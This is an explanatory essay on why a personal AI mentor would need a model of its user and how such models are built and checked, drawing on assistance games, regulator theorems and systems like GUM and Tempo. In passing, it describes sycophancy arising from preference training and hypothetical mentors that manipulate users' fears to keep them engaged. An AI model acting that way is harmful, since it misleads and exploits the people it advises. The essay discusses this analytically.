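# Why a personal AI mentor would need a model of its user, and how that model could be checked

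## What is a personal AI mentor, and what is a model of the user?

A personal AI mentor is an AI system that advises one person over months or years on matters such as careers, relationships, habits and personal development, and that may disagree with them. It would most likely be built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learns from very large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. People already ask general chatbots for this kind of advice, but systems designed to be mentors exist mainly in proposals, which differ a good deal about what a mentor should do.

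In an invented example, an engineer's employer has offered her a management post. She reads job adverts most evenings but has not applied for any of the jobs. She has to give her employer an answer, and she asks an AI system for help.

The response she gets depends on the kind of system she uses. An assistant carries out requests, so if she asks for a letter accepting the post, it writes the letter. A companion keeps her company. She might tell it about her day, and the product succeeds if she enjoys the conversation and comes back. A digital twin imitates its owner, so it would write the letter she would have written, in her own style. A mentor would have to consider whether she should accept the post at all, and it might point out that her reasons for accepting don't seem to fit with how she spends her evenings. One program can do all of these things at different times. The four kinds of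 system differ more in purpose than in how they are built.

### Three recent proposals

The independent writer Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes giving each person a language model that emulates their personality, values and preferences. The user, whom Gwern calls the principal, would decide what is worth doing, and the model would do it or direct other AI systems to do it. When the model is uncertain what the principal wants, the principal would answer a question, and the model would be trained on the answer to avoid repeating the question. The first of three design principles, "enhancement", means that the system amplifies the person and does not replace them. "Sovereignty" rules out any steering that does not derive from the principal, and "self-actualization" requires the system to help the principal develop their ideals, morals and personality. This last principle makes the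 system something of a mentor, but sovereignty limits the mentoring, since any disagreement would have to start from values the principal already holds. Gwern also wants to limit the time the principal spends with the system, and expects the questions to dwindle to a few hard ones a day. *Guardian Angels* argues for a design and reports no results. In summer 2026 Gwern was still exploring a first prototype, to be trained on Gwern's own archive of chat logs, essays and posts.

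Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the research organisation presents as a rough note, describes five tools under the name "angels-on-the-shoulder", two of which come close to mentoring. "Reflection scaffolding" is an AI coach that mostly lets the user talk, asks questions, and pushes back where something seems wrong. It would keep an encrypted "psychological map of the user", made up of knowledge and hypotheses, on the user's own device. Forethought suggests starting with decisions such as whether to take a new job in another city, which is close to the engineer's problem. The other tool, "guardian angels", shares little with Gwern's proposal except the name. It would run on top of a person's mail, chat and documents and speak up when they seem about to do something they will regret, such as sending an angry email. Both tools aim at what the user will endorse on later reflection.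 Forethought concedes that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, and that those with most to gain from a reflective coach may be the least willing to try one.

A position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning makes the most explicit comparison with human mentors. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for the user's long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They say people trust mentors, coaches and therapists because those advisers are willing to say unwelcome things. Users of the new mode would choose whether the system acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would give a short reason for any disagreement, tied to the user's stated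 goals or to evidence, and the user could always overrule it. They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can leave it, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. They would keep current training methods for coding, summarising and similar work.

In Gwern's proposal, unwelcome advice would have to come from the principal's own values; in Forethought's, from what the user will later endorse; and in Anderson and colleagues', from how the user's life goes over the following weeks or years. The difference matters in a case like the engineer's. A faithful copy of her would presumably hesitate over the post just as she does. To help her decide, the system would need some idea of what she would think on reflection, or of what would be good for her, and it couldn't get either simply by reproducing her present views.

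### The user model

A user model is whatever a system holds that represents a particular person and shapes what the system says to them. It can be written out or held in the system's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a language model's replies. A written user model can be as plain as a page of notes recording that the engineer has an offer of a management post and prefers short answers. A user model can be in the weights if, for example, someone has trained the language model further on her messages and its replies to her have changed as a result, but then nobody can simply read in the weights what the model represents about her.

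Much of what a system holds about a person is a record, such as a log showing that the engineer opened eleven job adverts on Tuesday. The system might infer from the log that she wants to leave her firm, but that inference may be wrong. The inferences a mentor would depend on most are about her hopes, needs and temperament.

Hopes are what a person wants for their future, including aims they have not put into words. The engineer may hope to run a department one day or to keep designing things herself, or she may have a hope she has never told anyone.

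A person's needs are the things their life would go worse without, whether or not they want them. She might need more rest, or colleagues she can talk to, and give little thought to either. A person's wants and needs can conflict. Anderson and colleagues mention the smoker who enjoys smoking, disdains the habit and worries about their health. Needs are harder to identify than wants, because a claim about what someone needs depends on a view of what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. Some identify well-being with pleasant experience, others with the development of a person's capacities. Anderson and colleagues don't choose between such views, and claim only that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide to well-being.

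Temperament is a person's stable tendencies of feeling and behaviour, which psychologists usually measure as personality traits. Examples are how readily the engineer worries and how much a day of meetings tires her. Developmental psychologists often use the word more narrowly, for dispositions that show in infancy. Temperament is relevant to the decision but doesn't settle it, because someone who finds conflict painful may still want to manage people and may turn out to be good at it.

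### What products hold about their users in late 2026

Large chatbots already keep simple user models. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, though what is available varies by plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has stored, but the summary is incomplete, so they can check only part of the user model this way. OpenAI also says that the sources shown under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it.

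Anthropic says that Claude saves its memory as separate topics during a conversation. The feature is on by default for individual users, but saving sensitive topics is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google's Gemini can draw on more of a person's records. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a service that links Gmail, Photos, Search, YouTube and earlier chats, with the user choosing which apps to connect. The service can also use Calendar, Drive and Maps data, and Google promises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". In November 2026 Gemini also gained a memory summary that users can view and change, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*.

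The engineer's browsing history is the record that would matter most. Microsoft's *Copilot Journeys* describes an optional feature of the Edge browser that sorts visited pages into groups by task, summarises each task and suggests a next step. It uses page titles, addresses, searches and chats with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and it treats time spent on a site as a sign of what may be important to the user. It leaves out sensitive sites such as banking and healthcare, and deletes older groups after 14 days. If the engineer switched this on, it might present her evening browsing as an unfinished job search and suggest how to continue. That summary would already contain a guess that she is trying to find a job and hasn't finished looking. The guess might be right, but she might equally be reading the adverts for a reason unrelated to applying.

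The companies' descriptions of these features have become more ambitious faster than their tests have. Gaertner's essay *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026) traces the change in wording. In February 2024 OpenAI advertised memory as something that "saves you from having to repeat information". By April 2025 the head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement of a process that assembles memory in the background from many chats, says good memory carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. For example, a vegetarian should get vegetarian meal suggestions, and a trip to Singapore should move into the past tense once it is over. These are sensible tests of recall and upkeep, but a system could pass all of them without being able to explain why the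 engineer never applies.

Gwern is harsher, calling typical memory features "laughably simplistic" collections of facts such as the user's city. Some systems now combine months of chats with mail and files, so this description undersells them. But more material does not guarantee a better account of the person, and the published tests have not settled whether it produces one.

### Training signals, proxies and criteria

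A system's replies to the engineer depend on its training as well as on the information it holds about her. A training signal is the measured quantity that training pushes a system to increase or reduce. For chatbots, an important part of this signal has come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare candidate replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. In the standard version, developers train a second model to predict these choices. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher on the prediction, which makes replies like the preferred ones more likely.

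Most of the people who do the marking don't know the person who will later read the replies. Gwern objects that the method learns an average preference rather than any actual person's, and cites research on simple summarising tasks in which people disagreed about the better answer as much as 35% of the time. People are unlikely to agree more often on harder questions, such as whether an engineer should become a manager.

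A second difficulty would remain even if the engineer did all the marking herself. The developers want replies that help her, but her preference between two replies only measures which one looks more helpful when she reads it. Her preference is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and the two can diverge when a system is optimised for the proxy. With working code, the reply that looks helpful usually is. But she may prefer a warm message saying that she would make a fine manager, regardless of how the post would affect her over the next two years. Training on such preferences tends towards sycophancy, which means telling people what they like to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests.

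A criterion, unlike a training signal, is an independent measure for checking an inference about a person. For example, a psychologist might check a guess about the engineer's temperament against a personality questionnaire. The measure must be independent because if developers have trained a system to win her agreement, her agreement is poor evidence that the system has understood her.

### An accurate model and good advice

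Whether the user model is accurate and whether the advice is good are separate questions that are easily confused. For a digital twin, they nearly coincide. Gwern would judge a guardian angel by, for example, how well it predicts its principal, how often the principal endorses its output and how much the principal has to edit its drafts. The aim is to produce what the principal would have said, only better, so a more accurate copy is almost by definition a better product.

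An accurate model of the user doesn't guarantee good mentoring. A system might understand the engineer perfectly, including her dread of difficult conversations, and still advise her badly because it knows nothing about the state of the firm. It might also use what it knows against her, for instance by playing on that dread to keep her coming back for reassurance. Forethought uses the term "fallen angels" for close relatives of its tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. An accurate user model would make such a system more effective at doing so.

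Good advice can also come from a poor model. Suppose the system wrongly concludes that the engineer is bored with engineering, and suggests that she ask to try the management post for three months before committing herself. That is reasonable advice for almost anybody in her position. If she takes it and is glad a year later, the system has helped her, even though it was wrong about why she was reading the adverts.

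## Why would a mentor need a model of the person it advises?

Advice that suits almost everybody, like the three-month trial, needs no user model. A user model is useful only when people who ask the same question should get different answers. "Should I take the management post?" seems to be such a question. Two engineers could ask it in the same words, and one might be happier running a department while the other would miss the design work within a month. The question doesn't include the fact that distinguishes them, so an adviser has to learn it some other way or answer without it.

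### The value of knowing what she hopes for

Some invented numbers illustrate how much that fact can matter. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the engineer hopes to lead and a 0.4 probability that she hopes to keep designing. Accepting the post is worth +10 to her if she hopes to lead and −10 if she hopes to keep designing, and declining is worth 0 either way. These values represent how much better or worse her life goes, in arbitrary units.

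An adviser with no user model knows only these odds. Its best advice is to accept, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 on average. An adviser that knew her hopes for certain would recommend accepting only if she wanted to lead, and its advice would be worth 6 on average. A more realistic adviser infers her hopes and is right 80% of the time, whether or not she wants to lead, so its advice is worth 4 on average.

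| Adviser | Average result if she hopes to lead (0.6) | Average result if she hopes to design (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user model, always recommends accepting | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Inference right 80% of the time | +8 | −2 | 4 |
| Perfect knowledge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

If the inference is right with probability q, following it is worth 10q − 4. That is 2 at q = 0.6, the same as recommending the post to everyone, and only 1 at q = 0.5. So an adviser that trusted a user model with less than 60% accuracy would leave her worse off than one that had never looked at her browsing history.

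The gain also depends on how much people differ and on the consequences of each choice. If 95% of engineers who asked this question hoped to lead, general advice would be worth 9 and perfect knowledge only 9.5. If declining meant losing her job, and this lowered the value of declining by 20 points whatever her hopes, she should accept, and knowing her hopes would not improve the advice. The argument therefore supports modelling the facts about a person that would change the advice. There may be few of these for any one question, but they are hard to list in advance for several years of mentoring because nobody knows what she will ask about next.

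### Assistance games

Computer scientists have a formal version of this problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, a number that measures how good the result is for the human. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities and updates it by watching what the human does. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn that the person wants coffee and help them get it, without coming to want coffee itself.

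Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot in an assistance game can play optimally using only the current state of the world and its current probability distribution over the human's reward. That distribution is the robot's model of the user, and the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at it. They also proved that once the robot has no more chances to learn, it should act on the average of the rewards it still considers possible. For the engineer, that average is +2 for accepting and 0 for declining, which is how the adviser with no user model arrived at its 2. An adviser that can still learn has a reason to find out more before recommending anything.

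The human has a reason to help the robot learn. In one worked example, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values staples slightly more than paperclips, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that took that choice at face value would infer a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by giving up 0.02 at first to show the robot that she values the two almost equally. The same reasoning favours an adviser that asks questions and a user who explains herself over an adviser that silently watches her browse.

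The game assumes that the human knows her own reward, but the engineer is asking for advice partly because she isn't sure what she wants. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally, but their faster method still depends on the human having full information. The reward in the original game also stays fixed, while a person's hopes may change over the years a mentor advises them. Even when a person knows their rewards perfectly well, their behaviour alone provably does not determine what those rewards are.

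For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the builder knows what the finished house should look like. The assistant's neural network has separate outputs for predicting the goal and the builder's next action, and the assistant uses both predictions to plan its own moves. AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of a standard learning method that had to work out the goal and learn to act on it at the same time.

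An assistant that predicted a simulated builder's next action and then took it, much as autocomplete does for text, built about 2% of the house. The assistant trained through the assistance game built 26% and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Predicting what someone would do next was therefore not enough to help them much, which is one reason to doubt that a good digital twin would automatically make a good mentor.

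Laidlaw and colleagues also had people build the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an AI assistant trained to imitate human helpers, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they broke one wrongly placed block, it would remove others like it.

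These results depended on a good model of how people act as well as what they want. Simulated builders that only pursued the goal efficiently built houses much faster than real players did and predicted those players' actions poorly. The most useful simulation combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions from five people. A mentor would face a harder version of this problem, since it would need to know how the engineer tends to behave under pressure as well as what she is aiming for. It would also have no measure of success in her career as clear as the number of correctly placed blocks in a Minecraft house.

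### The claim that a model is unavoidable

The argument so far is that a user model can be useful. Some theorists go further and claim that anything good enough at its job must contain a model of what it deals with, even if its designers didn't put one there. If this applied to advice, any competent mentor would have a user model, so nobody would need to argue for one.

The best-known source for the idea is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to a changing system to keep the outcome under control. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, who has to allow for the bird's path, the wind and the light. They counted regulation as successful when the outcomes had the lowest possible entropy, meaning they varied as little as possible. Their theorem is that, among the most successful regulators, the simplest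 always responds to the same state of the system with the same action.

To prove this, suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. It could make the outcomes less varied by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it can't be among the most successful regulators. A successful regulator may still vary between actions that lead to the same outcome, but that variation serves no purpose, and the simplest regulator does without it.

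This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The "model" is only a rule that assigns an action to each state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule may assign the same action to every state. An adviser that tells everyone to accept the post follows such a rule. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the outcomes are good. If an adviser's clients all ended up equally miserable, the adviser would still count as a perfect regulator. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they considered those regulators needlessly complicated.

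John Wentworth raised a further objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), which is that the proof lets the regulator see the state of the system directly. An adviser that could see the engineer's hopes directly would not need to infer them, so the theorem leaves out the hard part of the problem. In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator receives some information, stores a summary of it, and only later finds out which decision it has to make. Under four conditions, the summary must be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the state of the system, given what the regulator has seen.

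Mentoring meets some of these conditions better than others. The information must arrive at different times, and in mentoring it does. The engineer might mention in March that she hated supervising a trainee, then ask about the post in October. Later decisions must also be varied enough that any difference in what the regulator has learned could matter to at least one of them. This is roughly true for an adviser on work, relationships and habits, but false for an app that only reminds her to exercise. The other two conditions are that the regulator decides optimally, which no mentor does, and that it stores as little as possible.

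Storage is the most doubtful of the four, because a company can keep every message the engineer ever writes. A system with the complete transcript could work out her hopes afresh each time she asked something, without a standing summary. In practice, a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Gwern argues that even a window of millions of tokens is too small for a lifetime of books, emails and calendar entries. A mentor that draws on such records has to select or summarise, and then something like Wentworth's result applies to whatever it keeps.

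### Models that competence requires

More recent theorems don't assume perfect decisions. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that can still make good decisions after a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model of those surroundings. Such a model represents what causes what, not only which things tend to occur together. An adviser who learned rules of thumb when jobs were easy to find would need this kind of knowledge to keep advising well in a recession.

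Richens and colleagues studied agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging world, and showed how to extract a model of that world from an agent's choices alone. Suppose an action sometimes leads to a particular result. An examiner asks the agent to commit to a prediction that the result will occur at most k times in n attempts, or that it will occur more often, and then to make the attempts. The agent meets its goal if the prediction comes true, so a competent agent picks the likelier one. The examiner repeats this with different values of k and estimates the probability of the result from where the agent switches predictions.

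The error of the estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible. For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.05 with goals of 201 steps. Better agents and agents with longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. The result does not extend to agents whose goals all end after one step, because such an agent can be optimal even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. This fits the difference between a mentor, which is supposed to help over months, and a chatbot trained to produce one agreeable reply at a time.

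Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a human. The proof requires a world that the agent can observe completely, whose rules don't change, and in which it can get from any state to any other. The engineer's state of mind is hidden, her reactions may change with age, and she can't go back to never having managed anyone. She will also face this decision once, not 50 times. The theorem may be more robust than these assumptions suggest. In a small simulated world, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, although those agents could still observe everything.

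A more important limit is that in these proofs somebody else gives the agent its goal, and the agent only needs to know how the world responds to its actions. For a mentor, the world includes the engineer, so a competent mentor would have to represent how she is likely to react to criticism or encouragement. The theorem doesn't require it to represent what she hopes for or needs. A system whose goal was to keep her subscribed would also need a good model of her reactions.

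*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to the mentor's situation because its proofs, which concern what an agent must remember, allow hidden states and require good performance only on average. Suppose two engineers send the same final message, but from their earlier conversations one has an 80% chance of being glad she accepted and the other a 20% chance. The adviser has to bet on the result for each. If its memory treats the two histories as identical, it will be right half the time on average, whatever it bets. If it remembered the difference, it would be right 80% of the time. An adviser that forgets the difference therefore loses three-eighths of the achievable success, and one that does better than this must distinguish the two women in its memory.

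This is the theorems' best support for the claim that a mentor needs a user model, but Nayebi states a restriction. To perform well, an agent needs to keep only the distinctions that its tasks test. If developers judge a mentor by whether the engineer likes the next reply, it must distinguish people who like different replies, but it can ignore what would make their lives go well. So a capable mentor will have some model of the engineer, but the facts in that model depend on what counts as success.

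### Advising without a model of her hopes

Another response is to design the adviser so that it never has to guess what the engineer hopes for. In 2024 Myers and colleagues proposed that an AI assistant could help people without inferring their rewards, by increasing their empowerment, which is roughly how much difference their own actions make to what happens afterwards. An adviser that wrongly decides the engineer wants to lead may push her into the wrong career. One that adds to her options leaves the decision with her and does less damage when it is mistaken about her.

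Suppose the three-month trial takes one point off her outcome whatever her hopes are, and by the end she knows for certain whether she wants to lead. She would finish with 9 if she does and −1 if she doesn't, which averages 5. That is better than the 4 she could expect from a user model that is right 80% of the time, and the adviser doesn't have to infer anything about her. When a reversible experiment with little downside is available, an adviser should usually suggest it before relying on its own reading of her character.

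Often no such experiment is available. The employer may refuse a trial, and some choices close off others. Managing people opens one set of careers but closes off another as her technical skills go out of date, and counting options doesn't settle which set matters more to her. The adviser also has to know which options she could actually take. A right to return to her old job is little use if she would be too embarrassed to exercise it. An adviser that tries to empower her can therefore do without a model of her hopes only when the options don't compete. Even then, it needs to know a fair amount about her abilities, her circumstances and what she could bring herself to do.

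Coaching, by contrast, usually leaves the choice of goals to the client. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes an AI coach for university students that works this way. A language model helps students turn an intention into a specific plan with a time limit, then follows up on it. In one example, a student picks stress relief as her priority, decides that playing the guitar would help, and settles on ten minutes a day, with the guitar kept near her bed. Shah and colleagues describe the choice of goals as "entirely user-driven". Such a coach can be useful without any view of what the student ought to want, and the lack of one protects her from an adviser pressing its values on her.

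Even so, GROW collects a lot of information about the student. It asks about her personality along the five dimensions psychologists commonly use, how she copes with setbacks, and what she values in work, relationships, health and leisure, then saves the answers in a structured profile. The personality answers affect how it coaches, so a student who seems open to new experience may get more exploratory questions and a conscientious one more planning. GROW returns to her answers about values when she sets goals. It can also influence what she chooses. In the guitar example, it had asked whether stress, sleep, study rhythm or relationships felt most important, and that list is already a guess about what students need.

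Thirty students used GROW for a week, with no comparison group. Most found it helpful for their goals, and several liked that it remembered them. One was pleased that it asked how she was coping with her midterms. Others found it repetitive, and one wrote, "It always agrees with me... I wish it asked more questions." A study this small provides little evidence about whether the coaching worked, but the complaint points to a real limit. A coach that accepts every goal can't tell the engineer, as a mentor might, that her goal doesn't fit with how she spends her evenings.

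The simplest alternative to modeling the engineer is to ask her. In robotics, Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can look again instead of relying on a stored picture. The same could be said of a person, since the engineer knows more about herself than any system will infer from her browsing history, and she can answer a question in a few seconds. Current chatbots seem to ask too little. Gwern calls most of them incurious about their users, and Laidlaw and colleagues partly blame training that rewards a single highly rated reply, which gives a chatbot little reason to use a turn on a question.

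The invented numbers also support asking. Suppose the engineer's answer about whether she wants to lead is right 80% of the time. Advice based on that answer alone is worth 4, the same as advice based on an equally accurate inference from her records. If the adviser has both, and their errors are unrelated, it can follow them when they agree and use the original odds when they conflict, which makes its advice worth 4.32. So once she has answered, silently inferring her hopes from records adds only 0.32, which hardly seems worth the intrusion. Inference becomes more valuable when she can't answer well. If her answers were right only 60% of the time, advice based on them alone would be worth no more than recommending the post to everyone.

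But an adviser that asks questions still needs a user model. It could ask thousands of things, and a question is worth her time only if some possible answer would change the advice. To choose one, the adviser needs a rough idea of what people like her tend to want and what the decision depends on. It also has to remember her answers, or it will ask the same questions next month. Those remembered answers make up a user model, with the advantage that she supplied its contents herself.

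### Whether the model must be explicit

None of these arguments requires a model that people can read. Conant and Ashby allowed that a model might have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", and the later theorems concern information that a capable agent must hold in some form. AssistanceZero, for example, predicted the builder's goal and searched through possible moves during training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and let the trained network choose its moves directly, the assistant did just as well. By then, whatever it had learned about inferring a builder's intentions was in the network's weights, and it could use this without planning from explicit predictions.

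*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The interpretation depends partly on the observer's choices, and the beliefs may be trivial. By this definition, even a mentor that gave everyone the same advice could have an implicit model of the engineer if the advice worked. A more informative question is whether the mentor distinguishes between people who need different advice. One can test this by changing what it knows about the engineer and seeing whether its recommendation changes.

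An explicit model is worth having because the engineer can correct it, although, as with ChatGPT's memory summary, other inferences about her may shape the replies without appearing in it. Nayebi offers a way to uncover some of those inferences. An examiner offers an agent a choice between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds. The odds at which the agent switches give its estimate of the event's probability, whereas an even bet shows only which side it considers more likely. The examiner could use this method to find out how likely a mentor considers the engineer to be in the management post, and content, a year after accepting. The estimate will be close to the truth if the mentor is good at such bets, and otherwise the procedure will at least reveal its mistake about her.

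## How can such a model be built from conversations and computer records?

A mentor can base its estimates about the engineer on material she already produces in her chats, her email and whatever she has on her screen. Most of the systems researchers have built turn this material into notes in ordinary language, which a language model reads before it replies. Developers can also train the language model on one person's data. A language model also seems to infer some things about whoever is writing to it, even without being asked, so researchers have tried to read those inferences directly from the model.

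### Notes from conversations

ChatGPT has kept notes on its users since 2024. In the original version, the model could add a sentence about the user to a list during a chat and consult that list in later chats. OpenAI now says these saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something, and tended to become outdated. In April 2025, the company added the first version of the background process that now builds ChatGPT's memory from past chats without needing such cues.

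Outsiders know most about the older list, because European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and some users have donated their copies to researchers. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. They searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "save" and found them in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search can miss requests phrased in other ways, but Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, allowed for misspellings and for Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and still found that ChatGPT had created more than 95% of entries without a request among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

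Dash and colleagues also used a language model to sort the memories by content. The model classified 52% of them as containing psychological information, and 73% of those as recording a desire, a category that covers preferences, aspirations and goals. This means about 38% of all the memories recorded something the user wanted. Many of these wants were presumably minor, but one entry described a user's "fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". If the same were true of the engineer, knowing it would help a mentor advise her.

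Dash and colleagues checked the notes' accuracy by comparing them with the users' own words. By their measure of word overlap, 84% of the notes came directly from what users had written. A language model rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like Nirvana, but could also have been choosing music for someone else.

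These figures measure whether a note is faithful to the conversation, but a faithful note can still be wrong about the person. If the engineer wrote after a bad meeting that she could never manage people, the chat would support a note saying she doesn't want to manage people well enough, though she might feel differently by the weekend. Zaman and Hoque found a version of this problem in health conversations, where ChatGPT's memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses.

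### Propositions from the screen

People tell a chatbot about only part of what they do. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead builds a general user model, or GUM, from what appears on a person's screen. A GUM is a collection of plain-language statements about that person, called propositions, each with a confidence score. A proposition can be about anything from the document someone has open to whether they like their job.

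In one of their examples, the first author switches between a draft paper and a video of an ice cream recipe. The software takes screenshots as the user types or clicks, and an AI model describes them in words. An audit step then checks whether the user would expect this information to go into the system, and blocks things like bank passwords. Next, a language model explains what the observation suggests, in this case that the user seems distracted. It turns the explanation into a proposition, "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10, and estimates how quickly the proposition will go out of date.

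Later, the system detects the user sending ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting and generates a second proposition, also with a confidence of 6. It searches its store for related propositions, giving more weight to recent ones, and finds the first. The language model then reads both, along with the observations and reasoning behind them, and replaces the old proposition with "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can lower confidence in the same way. A proposition that falls to zero stays in the store but normally no longer appears in searches.

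Here, two propositions that each had a confidence of 6 became a certainty, and an interest in recipes became a distraction. The author admits to the habit, so no harm was done. But the same steps could lead a mentor to conclude, from a few evenings of looking at job adverts, that "User is determined to leave her firm", with a confidence of 10.

In the main test, 18 people each fed 200 emails into the system and judged ten of the resulting propositions. They marked 76% as accurate, including all of those with a confidence of 10. Simpler versions that couldn't search or revise old propositions did about as well, at 73% and 74%, although participants preferred the full system's propositions when they compared them. Some errors came from the emails themselves. For example, one participant's model included an interest drawn from a phishing email.

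Shaikh and colleagues also tested how well the confidence scores predicted accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for an accurate proposition and 0 for an inaccurate one. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, much better than the 0.36 scored by a version without the search step, but only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a system would have got by giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76.

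In a second test, five people ran the system on their own computers for five days. They rated 79% of the propositions as accurate, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, which is worse than the score of about 0.17 that the system would have earned by giving every proposition a confidence of 0.79. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which Shaikh and colleagues consider safer than overconfidence. But a mentor needs to choose which of its beliefs about the engineer to check with her, and confidence scores like these would not help it much.

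### From actions to life goals

Most GUM propositions describe what someone is doing or what they are like, and few describe what they are working towards. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that tries to identify what the psychologist Robert Emmons called personal strivings, the goals someone keeps returning to across different parts of their life. Of the systems researchers have tested with people, Tempo comes closest to modelling hopes.

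Before Tempo starts watching, the user answers twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses, recent changes and priorities. They do not have to name any goals. Tempo then takes screenshots and builds a hierarchy with four levels:

- **Operations** are single events on the screen, such as a search.
- **Actions** are groups of operations with one purpose. Messaging a friend about football, searching for a player's retirement and reading his biography make up one action, even though they happen in different apps.
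- **Activities** are patterns of actions that recur and share a motive.
- **Strivings** are the long-term pursuits that the activities seem to serve.

In the first author's case, Tempo grouped watching classical music, ordering food and following election news into an activity about managing homesickness. It combined this activity with some research into health monitoring for family members and inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad. After proposing a set of strivings, the language model critiques them and may merge or split them.

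Sapkota and colleagues let users edit the hierarchy because they don't think more data or better models can always settle what someone's goals are. Sapkota, for instance, found that Tempo had filed some administrative messages under an effort to become better known in the field. When Sapkota removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to research and merged two strivings into one. Users can also reword strivings and activities, and Tempo keeps their wording in later rounds of inference.

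That protection gives the user the final say, which is awkward for a mentor that should be able to disagree. If the engineer relabelled her evening reading as "keeping up with the industry", Tempo would have to keep that label even if she then drafted many job applications. A mentor could keep her edit and record its own interpretation beside it, marked as the mentor's.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. Three versions ran on the same screenshots: the full system, one without the user's twelve answers, and one without the answers or the hierarchy, which went straight from observations to strivings. Participants then rated the strivings without knowing which version had produced them. On a scale from −3 to +3, the full system's strivings averaged 1.25 for accuracy, and 80% scored 1 or higher. For each of the other two versions, 79% scored 1 or higher, so the accuracy ratings can't be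 credited to Tempo's design.

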